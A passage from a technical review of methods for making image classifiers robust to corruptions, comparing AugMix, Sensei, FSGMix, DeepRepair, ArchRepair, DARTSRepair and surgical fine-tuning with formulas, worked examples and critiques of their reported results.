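Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix to make a network robust to corruptions it has never seen. It uses simple operations such as rotation, shearing, shifting and solarisation. They left out noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast, because these resemble the benchmark's corruptions. For each training image x, AugMix does the following:

1. It builds three chains, each of which applies one to three random operations in sequence.
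2. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and averages the results pixel by pixel: x_aug = w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x).
3. It draws a random number m between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original: x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·x_aug.

A long chain of augmentations can distort an image beyond recognition. Averaging the images produced by several short chains gives variety with less distortion, and blending in the original image limits the distortion further.

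AugMix makes two such copies of every image and trains the network to give the same answer on all three versions. Let p, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the clean image and its two copies, and let M be their average. The loss is

L = (usual classification loss of p) + λ · JS(p, p₁, p₂)

JS(p, p₁, p₂) = [ KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ] / 3

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. KL(p‖M), the sum over classes of p · ln(p/M), measures how far a prediction p lies from the average prediction M. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 and 0.3 on the two copies, with the rest on "deer". M is 0.6 for frog and 0.4 for deer, the three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, and JS is their average, 0.137. If the three predictions agreed, JS would be zero. Only the clean image enters the classification loss, so the copies affect the network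 only through the JS term.

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix lowered the average error of four types of network from 29.0% to 12.5%, while their clean error changed little, from 5.4% to 5.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested each part of the method on one of the four, a WideResNet. One random chain per image lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Mixing chains without the consistency loss gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%, so most of the gain came from random variety alone.

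On ImageNet, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding copies of the training photographs in other visual styles lowered the mCE to 64.9 but raised the clean error to 25.2%. Zhang and colleagues list an mCE of 64.1 for AugMix on ImageNet. This is probably the combined result, which the text of the AugMix paper gives as 64.1 rather than 64.9. If so, their comparison understates AR2's lead over AugMix alone by about four points.

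### Sensei

Random alterations spend much of the training on images that the network already handles. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed a remedy from software testing, where a fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on mutated inputs. Their tool, Sensei, searches for the variant of each training image that the network currently handles worst and trains on it in place of the original. In symbols, it approximates

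minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over t of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss and t for a permitted variation. There are six kinds of variation: rotation by up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to 10% of the image size, and slight shearing, zooming, brightening or contrast changes.

Sensei uses a genetic algorithm to search for variations of training images. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as a one-degree rotation and a two-pixel shift. In each pass over the training data, Sensei makes new candidates for every image by changing one setting at random or by combining settings from two existing candidates. It keeps the candidates with the highest loss as parents for the next pass and trains the network on the top one. As the network learns to handle one variation, the search moves on to others.

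Gao and colleagues tested Sensei on 15 networks and five datasets: traffic signs, clothing, digits, faces and CIFAR-10. They counted a test image as a success only if the network classified every tested variation of it correctly. This worst-case measure is closer to adversarial robustness than to the averages on CIFAR-10-C, so ordinary networks do badly on it.

| Training method | Rotation, shift and shear, 15 networks (%) | All six variations, 13 networks (%) |
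|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Random variation | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| Worst of ten random variations | 75.3 | 59.4 |
| Sensei | 79.9 | 66.0 |

Clean accuracy rose on four of the datasets, for example from 88.0% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but fell from 92.8% to 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

Sensei works during the original training and finds failures among variations that a developer has listed in advance. It was not designed to start from an existing failure set. If a camera starts to record fog, Sensei will not search for failures on fog unless the developer listed it.

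In one experiment relevant to repair, Gao and colleagues took networks that had finished ordinary training, found the worst variant of each training image, and trained for five more passes with these fixed variants added. This gave 43.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.7% for Sensei. One possible reason is that a fixed set of failures becomes less useful as the network learns it, but Sensei also trained on altered images for far longer.

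### FSGMix

In FSGMix, short for few-shot guided mix, Ren and colleagues kept AugMix's consistency loss but learned the mixing weights from failures. The method uses three operations (autocontrast, rotation and solarisation) and their four combinations, which gives seven altered versions O₁(x) to O₇(x) of any image x. A weighted sum of the seven is the augmented image. FSGMix chooses the weights in three steps:

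1. For each failure x_j with label y_j, it looks for seven weights that let the existing network classify the weighted sum correctly. It minimises the loss J( f( w₁O₁(x_j) + … + w₇O₇(x_j) ), y_j ) by gradient descent, which changes the weights w and leaves the network f alone.
2. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution with several bell-shaped peaks, to the resulting 1,000 sets of weights. The mixture records which weights tend to occur together.
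3. For each image in the training data, it draws two sets of weights from the mixture, makes two altered copies and trains the network with AugMix's loss.

The first and third steps are only loosely connected. Weights that make a failure recognisable must partly undo its degradation, but applying them to a clean image will not generally reproduce that degradation. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the training helps.

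Ren and colleagues tested it on the blend of rotation, contrast adjustment and solarisation described earlier. The table gives accuracy on held-out failures, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Failure set alone (%) | Failure set and clean training data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.7 | 15.4 |
| AugMix | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| FSGMix with one fixed set of weights | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| FSGMix with independent weights | 22.1 | 26.9 |
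| FSGMix with the Gaussian mixture | 26.9 | 27.2 |

FSGMix beat AugMix by 4.6 points with the failure set alone, but by only 0.9 points when the clean training data were added. Ren and colleagues do not report the spread across the ten runs, so it is unclear whether the smaller lead is reliable. The learned weights therefore seem most useful when the original training data are missing.

These scores are low for such a favourable test. The degradation was a mixture of the same operations that FSGMix and AugMix used for training, so both methods could in principle have generated it exactly. FSGMix still left almost three quarters of the held-out failures unfixed, and random guessing among ten classes would get 10% right.

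Ren and colleagues also tested the repaired networks on three other random blends of the same operations. FSGMix scored 22 to 23% after training on the failure set alone, and 19 to 23% with the clean data added. This shows some transfer, but only between blends that use the same operations in different proportions. They did not test AugMix on these blends, so it is unclear whether the failures contributed to the transfer. They also did not report any method's accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear whether FSGMix lowers it.

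### DeepRepair

FSGMix can only combine operations that somebody has supplied, and no mixture of rotation and solarisation looks like snow. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepRepair*, instead took the alteration from the failures themselves by means of style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another. A common version, used in *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, passes both images through a trained network and adjusts the resulting features:

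new feature = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

Here c is a channel of features from the content image, s is the same channel from the style image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation. The output features keep the layout of the content image but take on the mean and spread of the style image. A second network turns these features back into a picture. If the style image is a foggy one that the model failed on, a clear photograph of a dog should come out pale and hazy but still show the same dog.

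DeepRepair first sorts the failures into five clusters of similar images and adds a style-transfer operation for each cluster to AugMix's nine ordinary operations. It then builds and mixes chains of operations as AugMix does. Only the first of the three operations in a chain can be a style transfer, partly because style transfer is slow. If all 14 operations are equally likely to come first, about 73% of the mixed images contain at least one style transfer. The failures contribute only their style, which is applied to clean images with known labels, and are never used as training examples themselves.

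To choose a failure from a cluster, DeepRepair favours images near the cluster's centre. For N clusters and an image at distance d_j from the centre of its own cluster, the printed probability is

P_j = (1/N) · ( 1 − d_j / (sum of all distances in the cluster) )

For a cluster of three images at distances 1, 2 and 3, the distances add up to 6, so the bracketed terms are 5/6, 4/6 and 3/6. With N = 5 clusters, the formula gives probabilities of 0.167, 0.133 and 0.100. These add up to 0.4, but each cluster's total should be 0.2. The bracketed terms in a cluster of n images always add up to n − 1, so dividing by n − 1 corrects the formula. The three probabilities then become 0.083, 0.067 and 0.050.

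In a cluster of realistic size, the preference for central images almost disappears. A thousand failures in five clusters means about 200 images in each. The bracketed term is then 1 for an image exactly at the centre and 0.99 for one at twice the average distance, so both are nearly equally likely to be selected. Clustering can still matter by giving small clusters as large a share as big ones, but only if each cluster is normalised separately. Dividing every value by the overall total of 199 would mean picking failures almost at random.

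This is consistent with an ablation in which Yu and colleagues removed the clustering and chose failures uniformly. With clustering, average accuracy on held-out failures was higher by 1.4 points on AllConvNet, 1.8 on DenseNet and 3.1 on WideResNet. Much of the gain on DenseNet and WideResNet comes from one low score for each model without clustering. DenseNet scored 43.9% on Gaussian noise but 61.1% on shot noise, and WideResNet scored 50.8% on shot noise but 62.7% on Gaussian noise. The two kinds of noise look much alike, so these low scores were probably accidents of individual training runs. Where DeepRepair has an advantage, most of it comes from style transfer.

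The main experiment tested three networks on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. AllConvNet is a plain convolutional network, while DenseNet and WideResNet are more elaborate. For each corruption, Yu and colleagues collected the failures at all five severities, used 1,000 for the repair and tested on the rest, which numbered from about 3,600 to 27,200. The AugMix baseline fine-tuned the same networks on the clean training data together with the 1,000 failures. The table shows accuracy on held-out failures for seven of the corruptions, with AugMix first and DeepRepair second in each cell.

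| Corruption | AllConvNet (%) | DenseNet (%) | WideResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 36.2 / 55.2 | 48.2 / 61.5 | 65.6 / 67.8 |
| Defocus blur | 47.9 / 69.0 | 64.6 / 72.0 | 79.4 / 75.0 |
| Frost | 41.8 / 63.9 | 62.1 / 64.0 | 70.0 / 74.1 |
| Fog | 29.9 / 49.1 | 48.4 / 57.8 | 62.1 / 67.1 |
| Contrast | 29.9 / 34.9 | 58.4 / 67.0 | 69.7 / 64.5 |
| Pixelation | 44.6 / 55.7 | 65.1 / 60.3 | 63.4 / 67.7 |
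| JPEG | 40.4 / 46.1 | 54.7 / 63.4 | 65.6 / 65.0 |

Averaged over all 15 corruptions, DeepRepair led AugMix by 16.6 points on AllConvNet and 6.8 on DenseNet. It had no lead on WideResNet, where the two methods had the same average over 13 corruptions. Yu and colleagues list the other two, snow and zoom blur, among those on which AugMix did slightly better.

Repair raised clean accuracy for DenseNet and WideResNet and did not reduce it for the third network. Zhang and colleagues later listed a clean error of 6.2% for DeepRepair on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.8% for AugMix. Accuracy on the complete corrupted test sets also rose, so DeepRepair fixed more errors than it introduced.

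Yu and colleagues tested whether repairing AllConvNet for one type of corruption helped with others. Each repair also raised accuracy on failures from the other 14 types by a similar amount, and by more than any baseline did.

### What the failures contribute

Yu and colleagues conclude from DeepRepair's shrinking lead that AugMix suits elaborately designed networks, while DeepRepair works consistently on all three. The pattern could also mean that DeepRepair's large lead on AllConvNet comes from a weak baseline.

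We can check this against the original AugMix results. The AllConvNet that Yu and colleagues set out to repair got 30.7% of the corrupted images wrong, almost the same as the 30.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for theirs. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network from scratch with AugMix, the error fell to 15.0%, so at least 51% of the old mistakes must have disappeared. As a repair baseline, AugMix fixed only 39%. DeepRepair fixed 55%, which is not far above the 51% minimum for full AugMix training. Fine-tuning may benefit less from AugMix than full training does, but in that case the experiment compares training procedures as well as the value of the failures.

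The other repair baselines are also weak. FSGMix fixed between 12% and 14% of the failures on average, depending on the network, and Sensei fixed 11% on WideResNet. The architecture experiment in *DARTSRepair* showed that a replacement network can fix that share of failures without being more robust than the original. In its own paper, FSGMix roughly equalled AugMix when it used the clean training data, but here AugMix fixed more than five times as many failures on WideResNet. A narrower set of operations may explain part of the gap. DeepRepair's large lead over the earlier repair methods is less informative than its comparison with AugMix.

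The transfer results make it doubtful that DeepRepair depends on imitating the target corruption. If it did, a repair for fog should help much more with fog than with noise. Imitation also makes it hard to explain why DeepRepair's lead over AugMix varied between corruptions. On AllConvNet, the lead was only five points for lower contrast, which is almost purely a change of style, but 16 points for elastic transformation, which moves parts of the picture around in a way that style transfer does not copy. Perhaps changing colours and textures makes a network rely more on shapes, whatever image supplies the style.

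*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* supports this explanation. It took styles from 1,000 randomly chosen paintings, as many as the failures DeepRepair used, and used no corrupted images. On CIFAR-100, style transfer alone raised accuracy on corrupted images from 48.8% to 62.3% and clean accuracy from 77.4% to 78.9%. The full method also uses a million generated training images and TrivialAugment, a simple random augmentation scheme. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy from 71.6% to 91.4%, cutting its errors by about 70%. DeepRepair fixed an average of 70% of the held-out failures on its own WideResNet, with a separate repair for each corruption.

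The networks and training data differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, and TrivialAugment uses operations that AugMix excluded because they resemble the test corruptions. Still, a developer with a strong network and the original training data should probably try general augmentation before collecting failures. Using failures is easier to justify when the training data are missing, as the FSGMix results suggest, or when the network is small. No one has run the direct test, which would repeat DeepRepair with paintings, or with failures from an unrelated corruption, and change nothing else. The test would also need an AugMix baseline trained without the failures, because the DeepRepair study's baseline was given access to them.

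### Successors since 2025

Researchers have continued to develop general augmentation methods that do not use failure sets. *Suppress and Diversify* calls augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists methods based on AugMix that mix styles, spatial distortions or frequency components.

The natural next step after DeepRepair is to replace style transfer with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step, often guided by text or another image. Such a model could learn a corruption from a few failures and add it to clean training images. Recent work has developed most of the components for this approach, but none of the methods below learns a corruption from a small set of failures and then tests the repaired classifier on other failures of the same kind.

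*GenDeg* (2024) describes a diffusion model that adds a specified type of degradation to a clean image. When the text prompt gave only the type, the model tended to produce extreme versions, so the final design also sets the strength. The model is meant to produce training data for networks that restore damaged images. It learns from existing pairs of clean and degraded images, which a developer facing an unfamiliar corruption would not have.

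Diffusion models can also change too much of the picture. In *Structure-retained low-rank adapters for weather synthesis*, Wang, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) added rain, snow, fog or cloud to 174 photographs of trucks with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. Without extra training, the model gave the strongest rain and snow but altered the scene more, so they trained a small set of additional weights to preserve the layout. Repair needs the same safeguard, because if an edit changes the picture so much that its label is wrong, the network will be trained on a false example. Wang and colleagues compared their method with B-LoRA, which can learn a style from a single image and so comes close to what repair from few failures requires. They measured image quality and visible weather but did not train a classifier on the generated images.

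Other studies did train on generated images, with good results on tasks related to classification. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) turned clear driving scenes into fog, rain, snow and night. A network that labels every pixel, trained only on clear and generated images, reached 78.57% on real adverse scenes, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. This again shows robustness without using failure examples, though it relies on knowing which conditions to generate. *FICGen* (2025) improved object detectors with generated images of degraded scenes, but the detectors also trained on more than 5,000 real degraded images, far more than a typical failure set contains.

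*SafeFix* (2025) is closer to repair because it starts from a model's mistakes. It identifies attributes that the failures share, uses a diffusion model to generate more images with those attributes, and uses a vision-language model to discard images that do not match the intended content. It improved accuracy on under-represented groups in a dataset of faces and in a ten-class subset of ImageNet. However, the failures came from rare content, not corruption. The method also works from a fixed list of attributes, so it would not repair a kind of failure missing from the list.

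The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop used to develop a text-reading model. The developers group the model's errors into recurring patterns and generate new training examples of each pattern. They keep the validation documents, and anything derived from them, out of both the training data and the generation step. They then measure the gain on a fixed set of hard examples and check separately that performance has not fallen elsewhere. Because they also use the validation set to choose the recipe, its scores are not an independent final test.

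## Using failures to choose which part of the network to change

The augmentation methods retrain every weight in the network, although only some of the weights may be responsible for the failures. If the failures reveal which part is responsible, a repair can change only that part. Changing fewer weights leaves less capacity to memorise 1,000 images and puts less of the network's old behaviour at risk. Researchers have tried changing the weights of a few layers and changing the architecture, meaning the operations a network performs and how they connect. They disagree about which layers to change.

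### ArchRepair

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ArchRepair*, borrowed a way of finding bugs in ordinary programs. Spectrum-based fault localisation, which *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) summarises, compares a program's passing and failing runs and ranks its statements by how likely each is to contain the bug. ArchRepair ranks neurons in the same way. Let p_fail be the share of misclassified images on which a neuron is active, and p_ok the share of correctly classified images on which it is active. The neuron's suspiciousness score is

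s = p_fail / (p_fail + p_ok)

Suppose a neuron is active on 80 of 100 misclassified images and on 200 of 1,000 correctly classified ones. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so the neuron's score is s = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A neuron that is active on the same share of both kinds of image scores 0.5.

A neuron can be active on failures without causing them, so ArchRepair also uses gradients. The gradient g shows how strongly a small change to the neuron would affect the loss, averaged over the failures. With G as the average gradient over the network's blocks, the adjusted score is

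ŝ = s · |g − G| / (largest |g − G| of any neuron)

If the neuron in the example has a gap |g − G| one tenth the size of the largest gap, its score falls from 0.8 to 0.08. A neuron with s = 0.5 and the largest gap keeps its score of 0.5, so it now ranks above the first. Qi and colleagues want to favour large gradients, but the formula uses the absolute difference, so a neuron with an unusually small gradient can also keep a high score.

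ArchRepair then takes the highest-scoring neurons, for example the top 50, and repairs the block (a group of consecutive layers) that contains most of them. On ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, adjusting the scores with gradients changed the selection from block 1 to block 4. The adjusted scores also selected the same block for failure sets of different sizes, while the plain scores did not.

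Inside the chosen block, ArchRepair searches for a better architecture. It treats the block as a set of points joined by connections, each of which can use one of six operations:

- no connection;
- passing the features on unchanged;
- average pooling, which averages neighbouring values;
- max pooling, which keeps the largest of them;
- a separable convolution, a cheaper filter that splits the work into steps;
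- a dilated convolution, a filter with gaps that covers a wider area.

Testing every combination would take too long. ArchRepair therefore uses differentiable architecture search (DARTS), which starts with a blend of all the operations on each connection:

output = sum over operations o of [ exp(α_o) / sum over o′ of exp(α_o′) ] · o(X)

Here X is the input to the connection, and each α_o is a number that sets the operation's share of the blend. Because the shares vary smoothly, gradient descent can tune them like ordinary weights. The search alternates between updating the weights on one part of the data and the α values on another. It then keeps only the operation with the largest α on each connection and retrains the block. The data are the clean training images plus 1,000 failures.

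When used to repair a ResNet-18 for Gaussian noise, ArchRepair raised accuracy on that noise from 61.5% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 15.9% to 17.8% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. Averaged over separate repairs for all 15 corruptions, the gains were 8.5 and 1.2 points. None of the five repair methods compared fixed shot noise on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where ArchRepair lowered accuracy from 17.0% to 15.8%. ArchRepair also did slightly worse than the original network when repairing for snow on Tiny-ImageNet-C and for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C. One likely reason Tiny-ImageNet-C results were weaker is that 1,000 failures give only five images for each of its 200 classes, compared with 100 per class on CIFAR-10.

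The CIFAR-10-C gain is weak evidence for changing the architecture. Arachne, an earlier method that adjusts the weights of selected neurons, reached 77.1% on Gaussian noise and came within a point of ArchRepair on average. The original network was also weak, with 85.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.5% for a ResNet-18 trained in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026). Almost any further training might improve such a network, and Qi and colleagues found that a repair for one corruption usually also raised accuracy on clean images and other corruptions.

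To test the choice of block, they repaired each of four blocks in turn, this time to fix ordinary mistakes on clean images. Before repair, ResNet-18 scored 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 scored 85.2%.

| Block | ResNet-18: neurons in the top 10 | ResNet-18: accuracy after repair (%) | ResNet-50: neurons in the top 10 | ResNet-50: accuracy after repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85.4 | 1 | 82.1 |
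| 2 | 0 | 86.4 | 1 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 85.1 | 8 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 88.3 | 0 | 87.3 |

The block with the most suspicious neurons was the best one to repair in both networks, and again on Tiny-ImageNet. The scores are of little use for ranking the remaining blocks, since block 4 of ResNet-50 had no neuron in the top 10 but was the second-best block to repair.

The accuracies themselves have a problem. Qi and colleagues say that they left the 1,000 failures out of the test. The unrepaired ResNet-18 got 1,500 of the 10,000 clean test images wrong, so it would score 94.4% on the remaining 9,000, more than any repaired version. If they instead tested on all 10,000, the test included the images that guided the repair.

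### Architecture and retraining in DARTSRepair

ArchRepair changes the architecture and the weights together, so its results do not show how much each contributes. Ren and colleagues separated the two in DARTSRepair, which applies the same kind of search to a whole network built from repeated copies of one small unit. During the search, they add half of the 1,000 failures to the data for the weights and the other half to the data for the α values. They then train new weights for the finished architecture. One version uses only clean images for this retraining, so the failures influence only the architecture. The other also includes the failures.

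The table gives accuracy on held-out Gaussian noise failures, averaged over five runs. For the last row, Ren and colleagues replaced the failures with 1,000 clean images altered by rotation, shearing and similar operations.

| Images that guided the repair | Architecture only (%) | Architecture and retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures selected for coverage | 18.3 | 87.8 |
| Randomly chosen failures | 17.1 | 82.9 |
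| Altered clean images, no failures | 17.2 | 58.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from retraining on the failures. When failures were used only to choose the architecture, they worked barely better than altered clean images, and the differences are well within the spread between runs. The preliminary experiment in the same paper also showed that a score of 17 or 18% is weak evidence of robustness.

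Ren and colleagues conclude that a few failures can guide the search to a more robust architecture, but their other results make this doubtful. Using up to 20,000 failures did not improve the architecture. An architecture found using glass blur failures scored 59.3% on shot noise, while one found using Gaussian noise failures scored 50.2%, even though Gaussian noise closely resembles shot noise. When they retrained the pixelation-guided architecture on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on clean images but only 0.2 on pixelated ones. It seems more likely that repeating the search sometimes finds a better architecture in general, regardless of which failures are used.

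The experiments lack a comparison with the original architecture retrained on the clean images and the same 1,000 failures. If the retrained network also fixed more than 80% of the held-out failures, the search would be unnecessary, and skipping it would save about 12 of the procedure's 44 hours.

### Selecting the failures

The choice of failures for retraining matters, and DARTSRepair selects failures that cover the rest. It measures the distance between images using the features in the network's last hidden layer. It starts with a collection of the clean training images, then repeatedly adds the failure that is farthest from its nearest image in the collection. This method is called K-center greedy selection.

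Suppose the features reduce to positions on a line, with the training images at 0 and three failures at 6, 9.5 and 10. The method first picks the failure at 10, the farthest from the training images. It picks 6 next, because 6 is 4 away from the failure already selected, while 9.5 is only 0.5 away. The paper's formula works this way, but the printed algorithm measures distances only to the training images, so it would pick 9.5 second and tend to collect similar extreme images.

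The selection requires a large pool of failures, here around 30,000. Computing the distances doesn't require labels, so in principle someone has to label only the 1,000 selected images, but they must still know that the others are failures.

Selected failures beat random ones by 4.9 points on the held-out failures, 87.8% to 82.9%. Part of this lead could arise because selection removes the most unusual failures from the held-out set, which may make the remaining ones easier. If the network with randomly chosen failures got all of those unusual images wrong, removing them would raise its score to about 85.4%, which accounts for half of the lead. On the whole shot noise test set, which does not have this problem, selection raised accuracy from 87.4% to 90.4%. Selection therefore probably helps, though not always by much. With three other search methods, its lead on held-out Gaussian noise failures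 was 4.4, 1.3 and 0.7 points.

### Transfer from DARTSRepair

Repairing the model for Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on shot noise from 45.2% to 90.4%, which removed more than four fifths of the errors. On the contrast corruption, accuracy rose only from 82.1% to 84.7%, which removed about 15% of the errors. The next table shows how repairs for four corruptions transferred. Each repair used selected failures in both the search and the retraining.

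| Test corruption | Original (%) | Gaussian noise repair (%) | Glass blur repair (%) | Fog repair (%) | Pixelation repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.6 | target | 63.9 | 32.1 | 43.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.4 | 76.3 | target | 70.1 | 65.5 |
| Pixelation | 76.3 | 80.6 | 83.7 | 79.9 | target |
| Defocus blur | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Motion blur | 82.1 | 86.9 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 84.1 |
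| Contrast | 82.1 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 92.8 | 81.5 |
| JPEG | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 85.9 |

Much of this fits the frequency account. Repairs for Gaussian noise, glass blur and pixelation, which all damage fine detail, each helped with the other two. The fog repair removed about 60% of the errors on contrast, the other low-frequency corruption, but left performance on Gaussian noise unchanged. The architecture from the fog search had reached 43.3% on Gaussian noise when retrained on clean images alone, so adding the fog failures to the training data cancelled an 11-point gain. That run may be unreliable, however, because its reported clean accuracy of 99.3% is implausibly high.

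Retraining on failures from one corruption can also help less on other corruptions than retraining on generally varied images. Retraining with the altered clean images fixed far fewer Gaussian noise failures than retraining with the selected failures, but it gave higher accuracy on 9 of the 14 other corruptions. On zoom blur, for instance, it reached 89.5%, compared with 84.2% for the selected failures. On shot noise, the selected failures gave accuracy 19 points higher.

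Whether a repair reduces accuracy on other data depends on the starting network. The network in the table was mediocre, and the repairs raised its accuracy in all but three entries, where it fell by at most about half a point. Ren and colleagues ran five more searches, chose the best resulting network and repaired it for Gaussian noise. Its clean accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.4%, and its accuracy on defocus blur, motion blur, brightness and elastic transformation fell by one to three points, although the paper describes the repair as improving robustness to the other 14 corruptions.

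### Surgical fine-tuning

If most of the improvement comes from retraining the weights, the next question is which weights to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) kept the architecture fixed and fine-tuned one block at a time while freezing the others. They used a small labelled sample of the new data, not limited to failures, and none of the original training images. They then tested on more new data of the same kind.

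The best block depended on what had changed between the original and the new data:

- For changes to the input, such as image corruption, the first block was best.
- For changes to the features of a class, the middle blocks were best. In one dataset, the class "vegetables" contained different vegetables from before.
- For changes to the output, the last layer was best. In one test, Lee and colleagues reversed the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that every picture of class 0 now had the label 9.

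The CIFAR-10-C experiments used 14 corruptions at severity 5 and a ResNet-26 with three blocks, fine-tuned separately for each corruption on 1,000 images. The ImageNet-C experiments used 5,000 images, five per class.

| Fine-tuning method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| All layers | 79.9 | 50.7 |
| Best single block | 82.8 | 51.6 |
| Auto-RGN | 81.4 | 51.2 |

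Tuning the first block beat tuning everything by about three points on CIFAR-10-C. It also helped with as little as one image per class, and its lead shrank as the number of images grew, as one would expect if freezing layers works by limiting overfitting. Still, most of the gain came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the choice of layers. Fine-tuning alone did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lowering a CIFAR-10 network's mCE only from 94.2 to 82.0. Lee and colleagues' result is another reason to suspect that AR2's fine-tuning baseline was weak.

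Finding the best block takes a separate fine-tuning run for each one, while Auto-RGN needs only one run in total. For each group of weights θ with gradient g, it computes the relative gradient norm ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖, scales these values to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies each group's learning rate by its scaled value. Weights with a large gradient for their size then change most. On CIFAR-10-C, Auto-RGN captured about half of the best block's advantage.

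### Why early layers suit corruptions

A corruption changes the pixels while the objects and their labels stay the same, so the later layers could go on working if the early ones restored their usual input. Lee and colleagues prove a simple version of this for a network with two layers,

f(x) = v · φ(Bx)

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ sets negative values to zero. Suppose the corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix A. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly:

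v · φ(BA⁻¹ · Ax) = v · φ(Bx)

If a faulty camera halves every pixel value, doubling the first layer's weights restores the original outputs. Changing only the last layer may not be enough. For example, suppose the entries of Bx were all positive and the corruption A flips the sign of every input. The entries become negative, φ turns them all into zero, and no choice of the last layer's weights v can recover the lost information.

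The proof covers Gaussian blur, but not pixelation, which cannot be inverted, or random noise, which is different in every image. It also suggests a drawback, since a first layer that doubles its weights for the faulty camera will treat images from a working camera as twice as bright as they are. Lee and colleagues tested only on the corruption used for fine-tuning, so their results do not show how accuracy changed on clean images or other corruptions.

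A second proof shows how tuning all the layers can do harm when data are scarce. It leaves out φ and uses a single hidden value, so the output is v(b · x). Half of the new data resemble the old data, and half lie in a few directions absent from the old data. There are too few fine-tuning examples to cover all the old directions. If v = 2 and b · x = 3 in one of the old directions, the correct output there is 6. When no fine-tuning example covers this direction, gradient descent leaves b · x at 3, so the output stays correct if only b is tuned. If v is tuned too, gradient descent keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, so learning the new directions almost certainly changes v. If v becomes 2.2, the output in the old direction becomes 6.6, an error the network did not make before fine-tuning.

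Lee and colleagues also added noise to the weights of a single block, so they knew where the damage was. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning every layer and 33.7% for tuning the last layer. When the noise was in the second or third block, tuning every layer did almost as well as tuning the damaged block.

### Comparing the choices of layers

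ArchRepair chose block 4 in ResNet-18 and block 3 in ResNet-50, while Lee and colleagues found that changing the first block worked best for corruptions. These results are compatible because Qi and colleagues tested ArchRepair's choice on mistakes with clean images. If a network mistakes a sharp photograph of a cat for a dog, the fault more likely lies in the later features, because the pixels are ordinary. Qi and colleagues did not compare the blocks on corrupted images. Doing so would show whether ArchRepair selects an early block when the problem is noise or blur.

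The selection rules also differ, since ArchRepair uses the gradient itself and Auto-RGN divides it by the size of the weights. Suppose one layer has a gradient of size 2 and weights of size 20, and another has a gradient of size 1 and weights of size 2. The first layer has the larger gradient, but the second ranks higher once each gradient is divided by the size of the weights, at 0.5 compared with 0.1.

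Pasichnyk tested gradient-based selection more thoroughly than either group. He divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers, ranked them by their gradients on misclassified clean CIFAR-10 images, and retrained the three that his method selected. This fixed 62 errors and introduced 55 new ones. He then repeated the procedure for all 35 possible sets of three groups. The selected set came 11th, which a random choice would often match or beat. The ranking was more useful for identifying which groups to avoid. Sets of low-ranked groups added 13 to 20 errors, whereas sets containing the top-ranked group removed six on average. These differences are at most 0.2 points of accuracy, and corrupted images might give a clearer signal. Still, a selection rule should outperform the alternatives, and few repair papers test whether theirs does.

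### Layer-wise and low-rank methods since 2025

Several recent studies support focusing on the early layers. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that shallow layers become robust to corruption early in training but later lose this robustness, and proposes reverting some of their weights. *Suppress and Diversify* measured how much each feature of a ResNet-18 changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the pixels. The share of stable features fell with depth. The paper then switched off half of the channels in the first stage and retrained a final classification layer on clean images. The network lost less accuracy under corruption when the more stable half remained. This suggests that correcting a disturbance early stops it from spreading. A training method based on this idea lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered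 clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

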